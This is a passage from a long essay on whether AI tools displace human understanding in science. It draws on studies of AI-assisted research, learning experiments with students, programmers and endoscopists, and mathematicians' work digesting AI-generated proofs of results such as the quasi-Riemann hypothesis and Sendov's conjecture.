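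The company gives a different account. Auguste Poiroux, who helped found it, told Scientific American that the team was too small to improve Gauss and work on Hariharan's project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It later tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised when Gauss produced all of it. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said, adding that he understood why outsiders might think the company had kept its progress secret. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) says the company "helped" to verify the theorems. According to Poiroux, the company gave Gauss only the published paper for the 24-dimensional case, although Avigad notes that this proof builds on the eight-dimensional one.

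Math, Inc. also worked with the project's leaders to give the team proper credit, and promised to help bring the code up to the project's standards. In March 2026 Avigad described the community as cautiously optimistic. Massot was right about the incentive but may have been wrong about the result, because community complaints and a company's concern for its reputation can make up for missing credit. They did here, but the dispute was public and involved a theorem that had won a Fields Medal. A company that overtook three graduate students on an obscure lemma would face much less pressure to return and clean up its code.

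If the revised code enters Mathlib and people build on it, AI will have sped up the understanding the project was meant to produce. But the project has already lost a thesis topic, because Gauss completed work that Hariharan's team had planned to base an undergraduate's thesis on.

### AI papers and the range of science

These few famous theorems show how the mechanism can work, but not how common it is. The largest relevant study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, covers 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. It found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. The model scored 0.875 against experts' labels, where 1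 is perfect.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Among junior researchers who went on to lead projects, those who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to do so, compared with 8.70 years for the others.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers from a discipline at random, found the centre of the group, and measured the distance from there to the furthest paper:

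knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the average position of all 1,000. They did the same with papers that had not used AI and repeated the process 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also clustered around fewer topics on a second measure, which does not depend on the single furthest paper.

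According to the study's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". The comparison supports a weaker claim, that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than an equal number of other papers. This may be true of papers that use any one technique. A thousand papers based on electron microscopy would probably also cover a narrower range than a thousand other papers. Some of the AI papers may also appear similar because their abstracts share phrases such as "neural network". And since fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, these papers could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by nearly 5%, however alike they were.

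Whether AI causes any narrowing depends on what its users would have studied without it. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. AI narrows science if it draws researchers away from questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, but not if most of its users were already working in data-rich areas. AI users' career advantages persisted when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that AI merely attracts people who would have succeeded anyway. But the team acknowledges that it cannot fully identify cause and effect.

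Hao and colleagues also report a finding closer to the question of understanding. Among pairs of papers that cite the same earlier paper, the share in which one cites the other was 22% lower when the earlier paper had used AI. They interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular topic without building on each other's results. But they also found that the papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics, by 3.46%. This may partly explain the lower share, since a cardiologist and a geologist who cite the same image classifier have little reason to cite each other.

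The study also leaves out mathematics and computer science, and most of the methods it covers are older than language models. Support vector machines, a technique for sorting data into classes, are among the most common. The study therefore provides some evidence that AI rewards individuals for working on crowded topics, but almost none about tools that deliver finished answers.

AlphaFold is closer to such a tool, and it arrived suddenly, so researchers can compare what biologists did before and after. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one, so AI moved attention towards less-studied proteins. Early-stage drug development had not made the same shift. The paper also found that the rate at which scientists determine structures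 by experiment had hardly changed, although it should have fallen if the predictions had displaced this slow and expensive work.

The two studies may be compatible. Researchers who need data to use AI have a reason to stay where data are plentiful. AlphaFold instead supplied structures for proteins that had none, which made those proteins easier to study.

### More papers than anyone can check

Researchers can also neglect understanding because there is too much to read. 凤凰网 reports that papers written with AI have flooded mathematics journals. Mathematicians referee these papers without pay, even though some of the people who submit them cannot understand their own work.

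You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a model of how authors respond when papers arrive faster than reviewers can check them. Reviewers check a paper properly with probability q and otherwise judge it by cheap signs of quality, such as polish. If claims arrive at twice the rate at which reviewers can check them, q is one half. An author puts a share e of her effort into substance and the rest into appearance, so as to maximise

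f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

where f(e) is what she gains from substance and γ is how well appearance pays when nobody checks.

Suppose that f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 2. The researcher's best choice of e, the share of her effort that goes into substance, then equals q, the share of papers that reviewers check. If reviewers check every paper, she puts all her effort into substance. If submissions then double and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers check only half the papers, and she puts half her effort into substance. If AI writing tools also make polish twice as effective, γ rises to 4 and her best choice of e falls to zero, even though reviewers still check half the papers.

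You et al. conclude that AI should check evidence instead of imitating reviewers' scores, since better checking raises q. Lean already does this for the correctness of a proof. But if mathematicians know that a program will check every step and that nobody will check whether readers learn anything, they have a reason to work on correctness and neglect the explanation. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth makes a similar point about science generally, using the analogy of widening a motorway when the hold-up is at the tollbooth.

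The model's predictions depend on its assumption that authors care only about their scores. An author who also wants readers to learn something will put more effort into substance than the model predicts.

### What cheap answers could free people to do

The opposing case is that a field can use ready answers to do more of what it values. Avigad expects mathematicians to use AI to do the kind of mathematics they already love, and to do it better. He sees no reason to be sorry if it helps them prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, suggests letting AI companies solve whatever major problems they like while universities train people and try to understand whatever they think important. Universities would then no longer have to compete with the companies, which he thinks a PhD student cannot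 do anyway.

This would require someone to pay universities for understanding. Mol worries about that too, asking why anyone would pay an expert's salary when a model can solve the problem for a few dollars. The case is therefore stronger as a description of what researchers could do than as a prediction of what they will do under the current rules for assigning credit.

Knowing whether a statement is true also saves effort. Before September 2026, a mathematician could have spent a decade trying to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth. She now knows that no such proof exists for the version of the problem that OpenAI settled, and she can ask which flows blow up and why. Number theorists can now rely on the many theorems they had proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

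People also learn from failed attempts, as Kummer did with Fermat's Last Theorem. But if an oracle had told him the theorem was true, he could still have looked for a proof and might still have found ideal numbers. A machine-checked proof that nobody could read would have left him almost as much to discover. It would mainly have changed the credit he could expect for his own proof.

A different objection is that science rewarded the wrong things long before AI. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a population of laboratories competing for influence. Laboratories that take less care publish more, though more of their findings are false. Those that publish most are more likely to produce new laboratories, which inherit their methods. Over time, care declines across the population and false findings multiply, even though no laboratory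 cheats or sets out to do worse work. On this view, AI makes papers easier to write, but the pressure to write too many comes from how institutions hire and promote.

Counting papers probably does reward less careful work in fields where weak results are easy to publish. This is less true of pure mathematics, because nobody could prove a famous conjecture by taking less care. The difficulty of finding proofs protected mathematicians from the worst effects of counting them, and AI has removed much of that protection. Mathematics departments that judge people by the theorems they prove may now be facing, for the first time, a problem that biology departments that judge people by their number of papers already had in 2016.

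## What the tools do to researchers' own understanding

Displacement is hard to show in a whole field because nobody can observe what its members would have understood without AI tools. It is easier to show in individuals, because an experimenter can give a tool to some people and not others, then take it away and test everyone.

A tool could affect a person's understanding in three ways. Ada may never learn to work out a braking distance, because the answer key is always at hand. Ben did learn, but he may lose the ability after years of looking distances up. Either of them may also overestimate how well they understand braking. The best evidence so far concerns the first effect.

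### High practice scores and low exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a mathematics trial with nearly a thousand pupils. The trial ran in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the pupils practised on a set of problems and then took an exam without help.

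One group practised with only their notes and textbook. Another also had an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, which ran OpenAI's best model at the time. A third had a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up, with advice from teachers, to tutor students with hints without giving the solution.

Pupils with the ordinary chat window scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those who had only their books and no AI, but 17% lower on the exam. Pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and did about as well on the exam as the pupils without AI.

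A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both AI groups were learning much faster. Comparison with the control group shows that the tutor did not reduce pupils' understanding, though it made their practice scores poor evidence of it. The chat window did reduce understanding, so correct answers displaced understanding in that group.

Bastani and colleagues found that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, mostly asking it for the answer. The tutor was more reluctant to give answers, but the researchers had also supplied it with correct solutions, whereas the ordinary chatbot often made mistakes, so it is unclear how much each difference mattered. The exam also came straight after the practice, so it is weak evidence of what the pupils knew a year later.

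### Six ways to use a coding assistant

Programmers learning a new tool are closer to working scientists than school pupils are. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for making a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

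The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. They were also not significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

The two researchers, who did this work at Anthropic, also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

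| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
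| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows all let the assistant write the code, but the two people in the first row then asked it questions until they understood what it had written. People who asked only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything, and they scored much higher.

These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. The experiment shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but only suggests which habits protect learning. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to learn.

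In another experiment, people had a reason to learn, and AI helped them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a subject such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Correct answers in later tests earned them tickets in a cash lottery. Students who were allowed to use ChatGPT scored 6.3 percentage points higher than those who were not, and they were still ahead a week later. They mostly used it to explain difficult ideas, and only 16% had it draft their answers. They spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up.

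Contractor and Reyes also report that more students in the AI group broke the rules during the test, so cheating might account for part of the immediate gain. But the result fits the table above and the experience of players who improved by studying games played by AI. People seem to learn less when they use a tool to finish a task and more when they use it to understand the task. Which they do depends partly on what they are rewarded for. A doctoral student whose supervisor wants a working analysis by Friday is in much the same position as the programmers.

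### Losing a skill: the colonoscopy studies

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who get used to the boxes become worse at finding adenomas without them.

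One study examined 19 experienced doctors at Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for detecting adenomas and then used it in some examinations but not others. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI. If the two groups of patients were similar, then in about six of every hundred patients the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

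The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the system, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). For example, the centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies after the system arrived, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting these losses are.

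A later trial in Norway found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them did worse at the end than at the start, and three did better.

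The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. But some of them did few examinations in the last phase, and when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the improvement over the first phase almost disappeared. AI helped these doctors find polyps but did not teach them to find more on their own, much as the tutor raised the Turkish pupils' practice scores but not their exam scores.

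The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors have to look for themselves again. They also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. Their margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

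Both studies concern attention and trained perception, not understanding in the sense of being able to explain something. A doctor who overlooks a polyp still knows what a polyp is. Attention and perception may fade or recover faster than an understanding of why something is true. A scientist who stops deriving results by hand may lose something different, and no comparable before-and-after study of scientists has established how quickly that happens.

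### Believing that one understands

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* that AI could make scientists overestimate how much they understand. They warned of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less", and described three illusions that could keep scientists from noticing the problem.

- A scientist with an illusion of explanatory depth thinks she understands a phenomenon because she has a model that predicts it.
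- With an illusion of exploratory breadth, she thinks she is considering every testable hypothesis when she is considering only those that AI tools can test. This is the personal counterpart of the narrowing of topics that Hao and colleagues tried to measure.
- With an illusion of objectivity, she thinks that an AI system has no point of view, or has all of them, and overlooks the views of the people who built it and supplied its data.

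The first illusion has the most experimental support. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how some of the devices work, and then to rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, but they fell much less when people had to recall facts, such as the capitals of countries, or retell film plots. People generally know whether they know a capital, but they seldom have to explain how a zip works, and seeing how its parts fit together may make them feel that they could.

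Later experiments suggest that people also mistake others' knowledge for their own. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves better able to explain unrelated things. A year later Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented phenomena to people, such as a rock that glows by itself. People said they understood the rock better if they had read that scientists could explain it, even though they had not seen the explanation. The effect disappeared if they were told that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret.

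Messeri and Crockett reason that scientists may treat an AI tool the same way, as a knowledgeable colleague who is always available. But these experiments mostly tested members of the public on things they had never had to explain. Scientists regularly explain their work to referees, students and sceptical colleagues, and having to explain zips made people less confident that they understood them. Scientists' training therefore gives them some protection, but less if an AI tool drafts the explanation, because they can then produce a clear account without discovering that they could not have written it themselves.

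Direct tests of AI users have had mixed results. The Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chat window did not think they had learned less, although their exams showed that they had. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people in an earlier sample without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People often overestimate their scores without AI too. The experiment also measured people's confidence in their answers, which is not quite the same as believing they understood them.

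The programmers who had used AI, by contrast, rated their own learning lower than the others did, and they were right. But they gave these ratings after the quiz, which had just shown them what they did not know. An unexpected test may lower a programmer's confidence, as writing an explanation did for Rozenblit and Keil's subjects. If so, false confidence is most likely to persist where nobody tests people's understanding, as when a scientist runs an analysis that AI has written, gets a plausible result and moves on.

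### What is known about scientists

None of these experiments tested scientists on their own research. The largest recent studies of scientists record what they do with AI but don't measure what they know afterwards.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all work for OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists had signed up for a free plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. To protect their privacy, a program sorted the messages by type and no person read them.

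According to a summary by 凤凰网, reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, and writing made up 27%. About two thirds of the scientists also used ChatGPT to develop ideas. In most messages about ideas, the scientist supplied the starting point, either a specific question (35%) or an idea to refine (36%). In 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose what to study.

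The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a task needed more expertise, which is reassuring. But the figure is hard to interpret. It would count a biologist's request for a shorter paragraph, which involves no checking, and miss a careful test of ChatGPT's code on data with a known answer if the code worked and she sent no further message. Repeated requests for clarification could also mean either that a scientist is determined to understand something or that she is lost.

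In a survey, 251 of these scientists estimated that AI made them nearly twice as fast, although about 45% said that time spent checking or correcting its answers limited its value (figures from *Nature*, cited in 许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). Such estimates can be badly wrong. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people have not necessarily become better at judging their own speed.

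*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's own survey of more than 600 scientists, which found that they saved nearly seven hours a week with AI and put most of this time into more research. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. The backlog suggests that many of them are using the saved time to generate more hypotheses, though some may be using it to understand their results better.

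A study of 226,000 US dissertations in science, engineering and mathematics, written by people still learning to do research, found AI-generated writing in 29% of those filed in 2026, up from almost none before 2023. Graduates with AI writing in their dissertations were 17% less likely to go into academic research and 16% more likely to go into industry, according to a summary in the newsletter issue *No. 030* (Torres, 2026).

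The study measured text and careers, not what the graduates understood. Its result could mean that students who let AI write for them never became researchers in the full sense. But a student with a job offer from a company may use AI to finish her dissertation quickly, and another may understand her chemistry perfectly and use AI to correct her English. Finding out what the graduates understood would require questioning them about their work without AI, as a good examiner does in an oral defence.

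*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same distinction across the wider literature, between records of how people use AI and studies that test them without it. It argues that researchers could close the gap with existing instruments. For scientists, a study might give some doctoral students in a laboratory unrestricted AI and others a version that asks questions first, then have both groups explain and extend their own results.

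### The comparison with calculators

Scientists have handed skills over to tools for centuries and mostly gained from it. Few physicists today can extract a square root by hand or use a table of logarithms, and hardly anyone thinks they understand less physics as a result. Physicists now spend the time that arithmetic once took on problems their predecessors could not have attempted.

Research on schools broadly supports this. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculators in mathematics lessons and found that they did not hinder pupils' skills, even when pupils took their tests without one. An earlier review, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, found one exception: heavy calculator use seemed to do some harm to average fourth-grade pupils, who are about nine years old and still learning arithmetic. The usual result with calculators therefore differs from what Bastani and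 colleagues found with unrestricted AI.

One reason may be that a person can judge a calculator's answer without the skill it replaces. If Ben presses a wrong key and gets 400 metres for the braking distance, he can spot the mistake without doing any long multiplication. He only needs to know roughly how large the answer should be and what the numbers stand for, and the calculator leaves both to him. He also has to decide to multiply the average speed by the time, whereas an AI system would decide that for him.

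Other skills are harder to give up, because people need them to judge the output. Shen and Tamkin make this distinction for programming. Remembering exact syntax matters less and less, since a syntax error usually stops the program from running and an AI tool can fix the error in seconds. But someone who supervises AI-written code has to read it, find errors and tell whether its design suits the problem. The AI group fell furthest behind in finding errors.

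A scientist who reads only an AI summary of a paper cannot tell what the summary left out. If she lets AI choose a statistical test, she won't notice that her measurements violate the test's assumptions unless she knows what they are.

Skilled people can still make poor use of good advice from AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. In other studies that Sánchez reviews, doctors became much less accurate when the AI was wrong, and doctors who had trained in using AI were still misled by its mistakes.

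Researchers may also be able to hand over the judging. A mathematician does not have to find the errors in a proof if Lean can, and more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study already used AI to evaluate manuscripts. Where a reliable and independent check exists, losing the skill of checking by hand may do no more harm than forgetting how to use a table of logarithms. But someone still has to decide what to check, because Lean cannot detect that a user has stated the wrong theorem. Most of science has no check as reliable as Lean, and a second AI model may share the mistakes of the first.

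Mol suggests that before asking AI a question, scientists ask themselves whether it is important to understand the answer. If it is, he has the AI ask him questions and withhold the solution. His example is an equation for how particles clump together, which contains an unexplained factor of ½. An AI system could tell him the reason in a sentence. If he worked it out himself, he would discover that the sum counts each pair of particles twice, because it includes a clump of five forming both from a two and a three and from a three and a two. He would then know to look for the same double counting elsewhere.

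People need some understanding to know which answers they need to understand. An experienced physicist can skip a routine derivation because she has done hundreds like it and will notice if the result looks odd. Her student can skip it too, using the same tool. If he does, their work will look the same at the time, but he won't have the practice he needs years later to tell his own student whether the tool's answer makes sense.

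## Recovering understanding after the answer is known

A field can accept an answer now and work out the reason for it later, just as a student can copy an answer today and understand it next week. Suppose a machine proves a theorem in 2026 that people would otherwise have proved in 2060. If they need five years to understand the machine's proof, they will understand the theorem 29 years earlier than they would have without it. This is the best reply to the displacement argument, and several results from 2026 support it. But it holds only if someone does the work of understanding the answer, and if there are still people with the skills to do it.

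### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The zeros that matter for the Riemann hypothesis lie in the critical strip, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, as Cook (2026) explains in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only a fixed gap between the zeros and the right-hand edge of the strip.

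OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and that the same is true of two families of related functions. The zeros furthest to the right determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from the standard estimate. The new theorem limits this error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). If x is 10⁴⁰, there are about 10³⁸ primes below it, and those powers are 10³⁵ and 10²⁰. Before October 2026, nobody had proved a bound with any fixed power below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker result.

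OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, and human experts had worked through it by 19 October, although they were only starting to work out what it could mean. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology were well placed to help, because the proof relies partly on techniques they had pioneered. It contains no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need them. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The lack of new concepts made the proof easier to understand, but it also gave number theorists fewer new tools than they might have hoped for. Bessis thought AI systems would be good at finding unnoticed connections of this sort.

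Other papers soon built on the result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), dated 12 October, retells the original argument and then uses its conclusion to strengthen it. Knowing that no zero lies beyond 7/8 removes a loss in one of the estimates, which gives a better bound, and the paper uses that bound to get a still better one. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) followed within days, with a limit still above 0.87. Thorner's *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026), also dated 12 October, proves a version for every number field, a much wider setting, but with a weaker limit of 1 − 1/6000.

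A few years ago, extensions like these would have been good evidence that their authors understood the original proof. They are weaker evidence now. An OpenAI system helped search for the improved bounds in the first of these papers, and an AI prover generated Thorner's proofs. So the number of follow-up papers can also become a misleading proxy for understanding.

People can also use a theorem without looking at its proof. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses the 7/8 theorem to lower the best upper bound on the constant from 0.2 to 0.13963. It states that the work did not involve examining OpenAI's proof or its formalization. The new bound was obsolete six weeks later, because the Riemann hypothesis and an earlier theorem by Brad Rodgers and Tao together imply that the constant is zero.

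A different *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) is better evidence of understanding. The original theorem includes functions built on the square root of −3, while the new proof works with numbers built on i, the square root of −1. Its author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a first proof, and the author then improved it. The new proof shows that a key sum grows no faster than about X^(599/600). The saving over X is tiny, but any fixed saving in the exponent is enough for a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. To have the idea, the author had to see that the argument might still work in another number system, much as a reader of the Gaussian proof about sums of two squares could see what to do with a² + 2b².

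Tao tried to bring more people into this work. On 19 October he published a sketch of a proof that rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros extremely close to the edge of the strip. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers to explore such arguments through an older problem, which was to show that a certain list of nine number systems has no tenth member. That problem has a well-known connection with Siegel zeros, and mathematicians solved it decades ago, so nobody could win the challenge just by producing its answer. Tao wanted people to use AI to improve their understanding instead of replacing it.

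### What digestion changed in Sendov's conjecture

Sendov's conjecture is easier to state. It concerns polynomials of degree 2 or more whose zeros all lie in the unit disk, the disk of radius 1 around 0 in the complex plane. The conjecture is that each zero lies within a distance of 1 of a critical point, a point where the derivative is zero. For example, x³ − x has zeros at −1, 0 and 1, and critical points at about −0.58 and 0.58. The zeros at −1 and 1 are each about 0.42 from the nearest critical point, and the zero at 0 is about 0.58 from both.

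By 2020, mathematicians had proved Sendov's conjecture for degrees up to 8, and Tao had proved it for all sufficiently high degrees. His method gave no easy way to calculate the threshold, so the degrees in between remained open. In August 2026 Lech Mazur used an AI tool to prove the conjecture for every degree, and verified the proof in Lean. Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the proof of Sendov's conjecture* that the result was not yet in a form fit for publication. He spent several days digesting it with heavy help from AI, and made four main changes.

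1. He put the proof in context. Readers of his version learn which cases earlier mathematicians had settled, why their methods left a gap, and what the new argument adds.
2. He simplified the argument and brought out its main ideas. The result is surprisingly elementary. It needs the fundamental theorem of algebra, which guarantees that a polynomial has zeros, and basic facts about Möbius transformations, a simple kind of map of the complex plane. The deepest inequality it uses is Maclaurin's, which compares averages of products of positive numbers. Tao's own proof for high degrees had needed more advanced tools.
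3. He found that the argument proves more than Sendov's conjecture. If a zero lies strictly inside the disk, there is a critical point at a distance of less than 1. Together with the known result for zeros on the edge, this settles the stronger Phelps–Rodriguez conjecture. That conjecture allows a distance of exactly 1 only for polynomials like xⁿ − 1, whose zeros are all on the edge and whose only critical point is 0.
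4. He used the same argument to give a new proof of the result for zeros on the edge, so one method now covers everything.

The third change is the clearest gain in understanding. The original argument could have yielded the stronger theorem, but a Lean certificate covers only the statement someone chose to check. The stronger theorem emerged only when a person who knew the neighbouring conjecture asked what else the argument proved.

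*Sendov's conjecture in Lean* then formalised Tao's digested proof, including the stronger conjecture. Starting from the readable account reduces the problem that Bastounis and colleagues found with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, although someone still has to compare that account with the formal proof.

In this case, the reply to the displacement argument looks right. A problem that had resisted mathematicians for decades had an elementary, readable proof about a week after Mazur's. Tao had already tried to solve the problem himself, and without the AI proof he might never have learned that such simple tools were enough. But few fields have someone with Tao's ability who has already worked on the problem and is willing to spend a week explaining another person's result.

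### Simpler proofs in computer science

Theoretical computer scientists have also been quick to simplify an AI's proof. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

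The same month, an Anthropic model refuted standard assumptions about two other problems. One, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The other is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof before publishing it. The exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths.

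These savings are useless in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.02, so the new method would save less than 2% of the steps even with no extra overhead. But researchers learned that the barrier can be broken, and they gained a method that may break it by a larger margin. Because they had little use for the algorithm itself, they had an unusually strong reason to understand the proof.

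### Maps of the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder test. On the day Alpöge released it, Bartosz Naskręcki was already working on a reading map, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. It arranges the argument's fourteen components in four layers and links them to the Lean code.

The first layer, which the map calls the arithmetic supply, contains the chains of theta lifts and other tools from modern number theory. These produce the second layer, a single hard estimate. It concerns a weighted sum over primes, G(x), adjusted so that its expected growth cancels out. The estimate is a ceiling on this sum:

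G(x) ≤ x^(½ + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2)

Here ε can be as small as you like, and there are such ranges with Y as large as you like.

The third layer uses this ceiling to rule out zeros to the right of the middle line. A zero with a real part of 0.7 would make the sum swing, with peaks that grow like x^0.7. At x = 10²⁰ that is 10¹⁴, while the ceiling is close to 10¹⁰ when ε is small. The argument combines the sums so that the effects of different zeros cannot cancel. If the sum stays under the ceiling throughout long enough ranges, there can be no such zero. The last layer uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left of the middle line, since each would have a partner on the right.

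The difficulty is in the first layer. Naskręcki's project checked separately that the later layers work if you assume the ceiling, and number theorists understand that kind of reasoning well. They do not yet understand why chains of about √x theta lifts should produce such a ceiling. The map names the tools and shows where the code uses them, but a reader could memorise all fourteen components and still not know what would happen to the ceiling if the chains were shorter.

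A second map has more obvious limits. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* draws each file of the code as a rectangle and colours it by field of mathematics. A program guessed the fields from the names in the code, and its guesses matched a language model's reading only about half the time. The map also highlights the steps in Alpöge's timeline, but marks some of the matches as weak evidence. Such a map can help an expert decide which file to open first, but it cannot show what the file is for.

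Written explanations have gone further. McBurnett lists several that appeared by 30 November. Rubinstein followed his 265-page guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account that lists the steps it takes on trust. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis that builds on Rubinstein's and Sernau's work. Holtz states that she does not derive one arithmetic bound, which belongs to the part of the proof that Naskręcki's map marks as difficult.

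People have made the proof shorter and easier to read partly by setting aside the hardest step. This is still progress, because twelve days earlier nobody outside the project could have identified that step. A graduate student can now learn most of the proof's outline in a week or two and then concentrate on the remaining problem. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) looked forward to learning more as mathematicians "collectively come to understand it", and they have been doing so.

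### Learning from chess and Go programs

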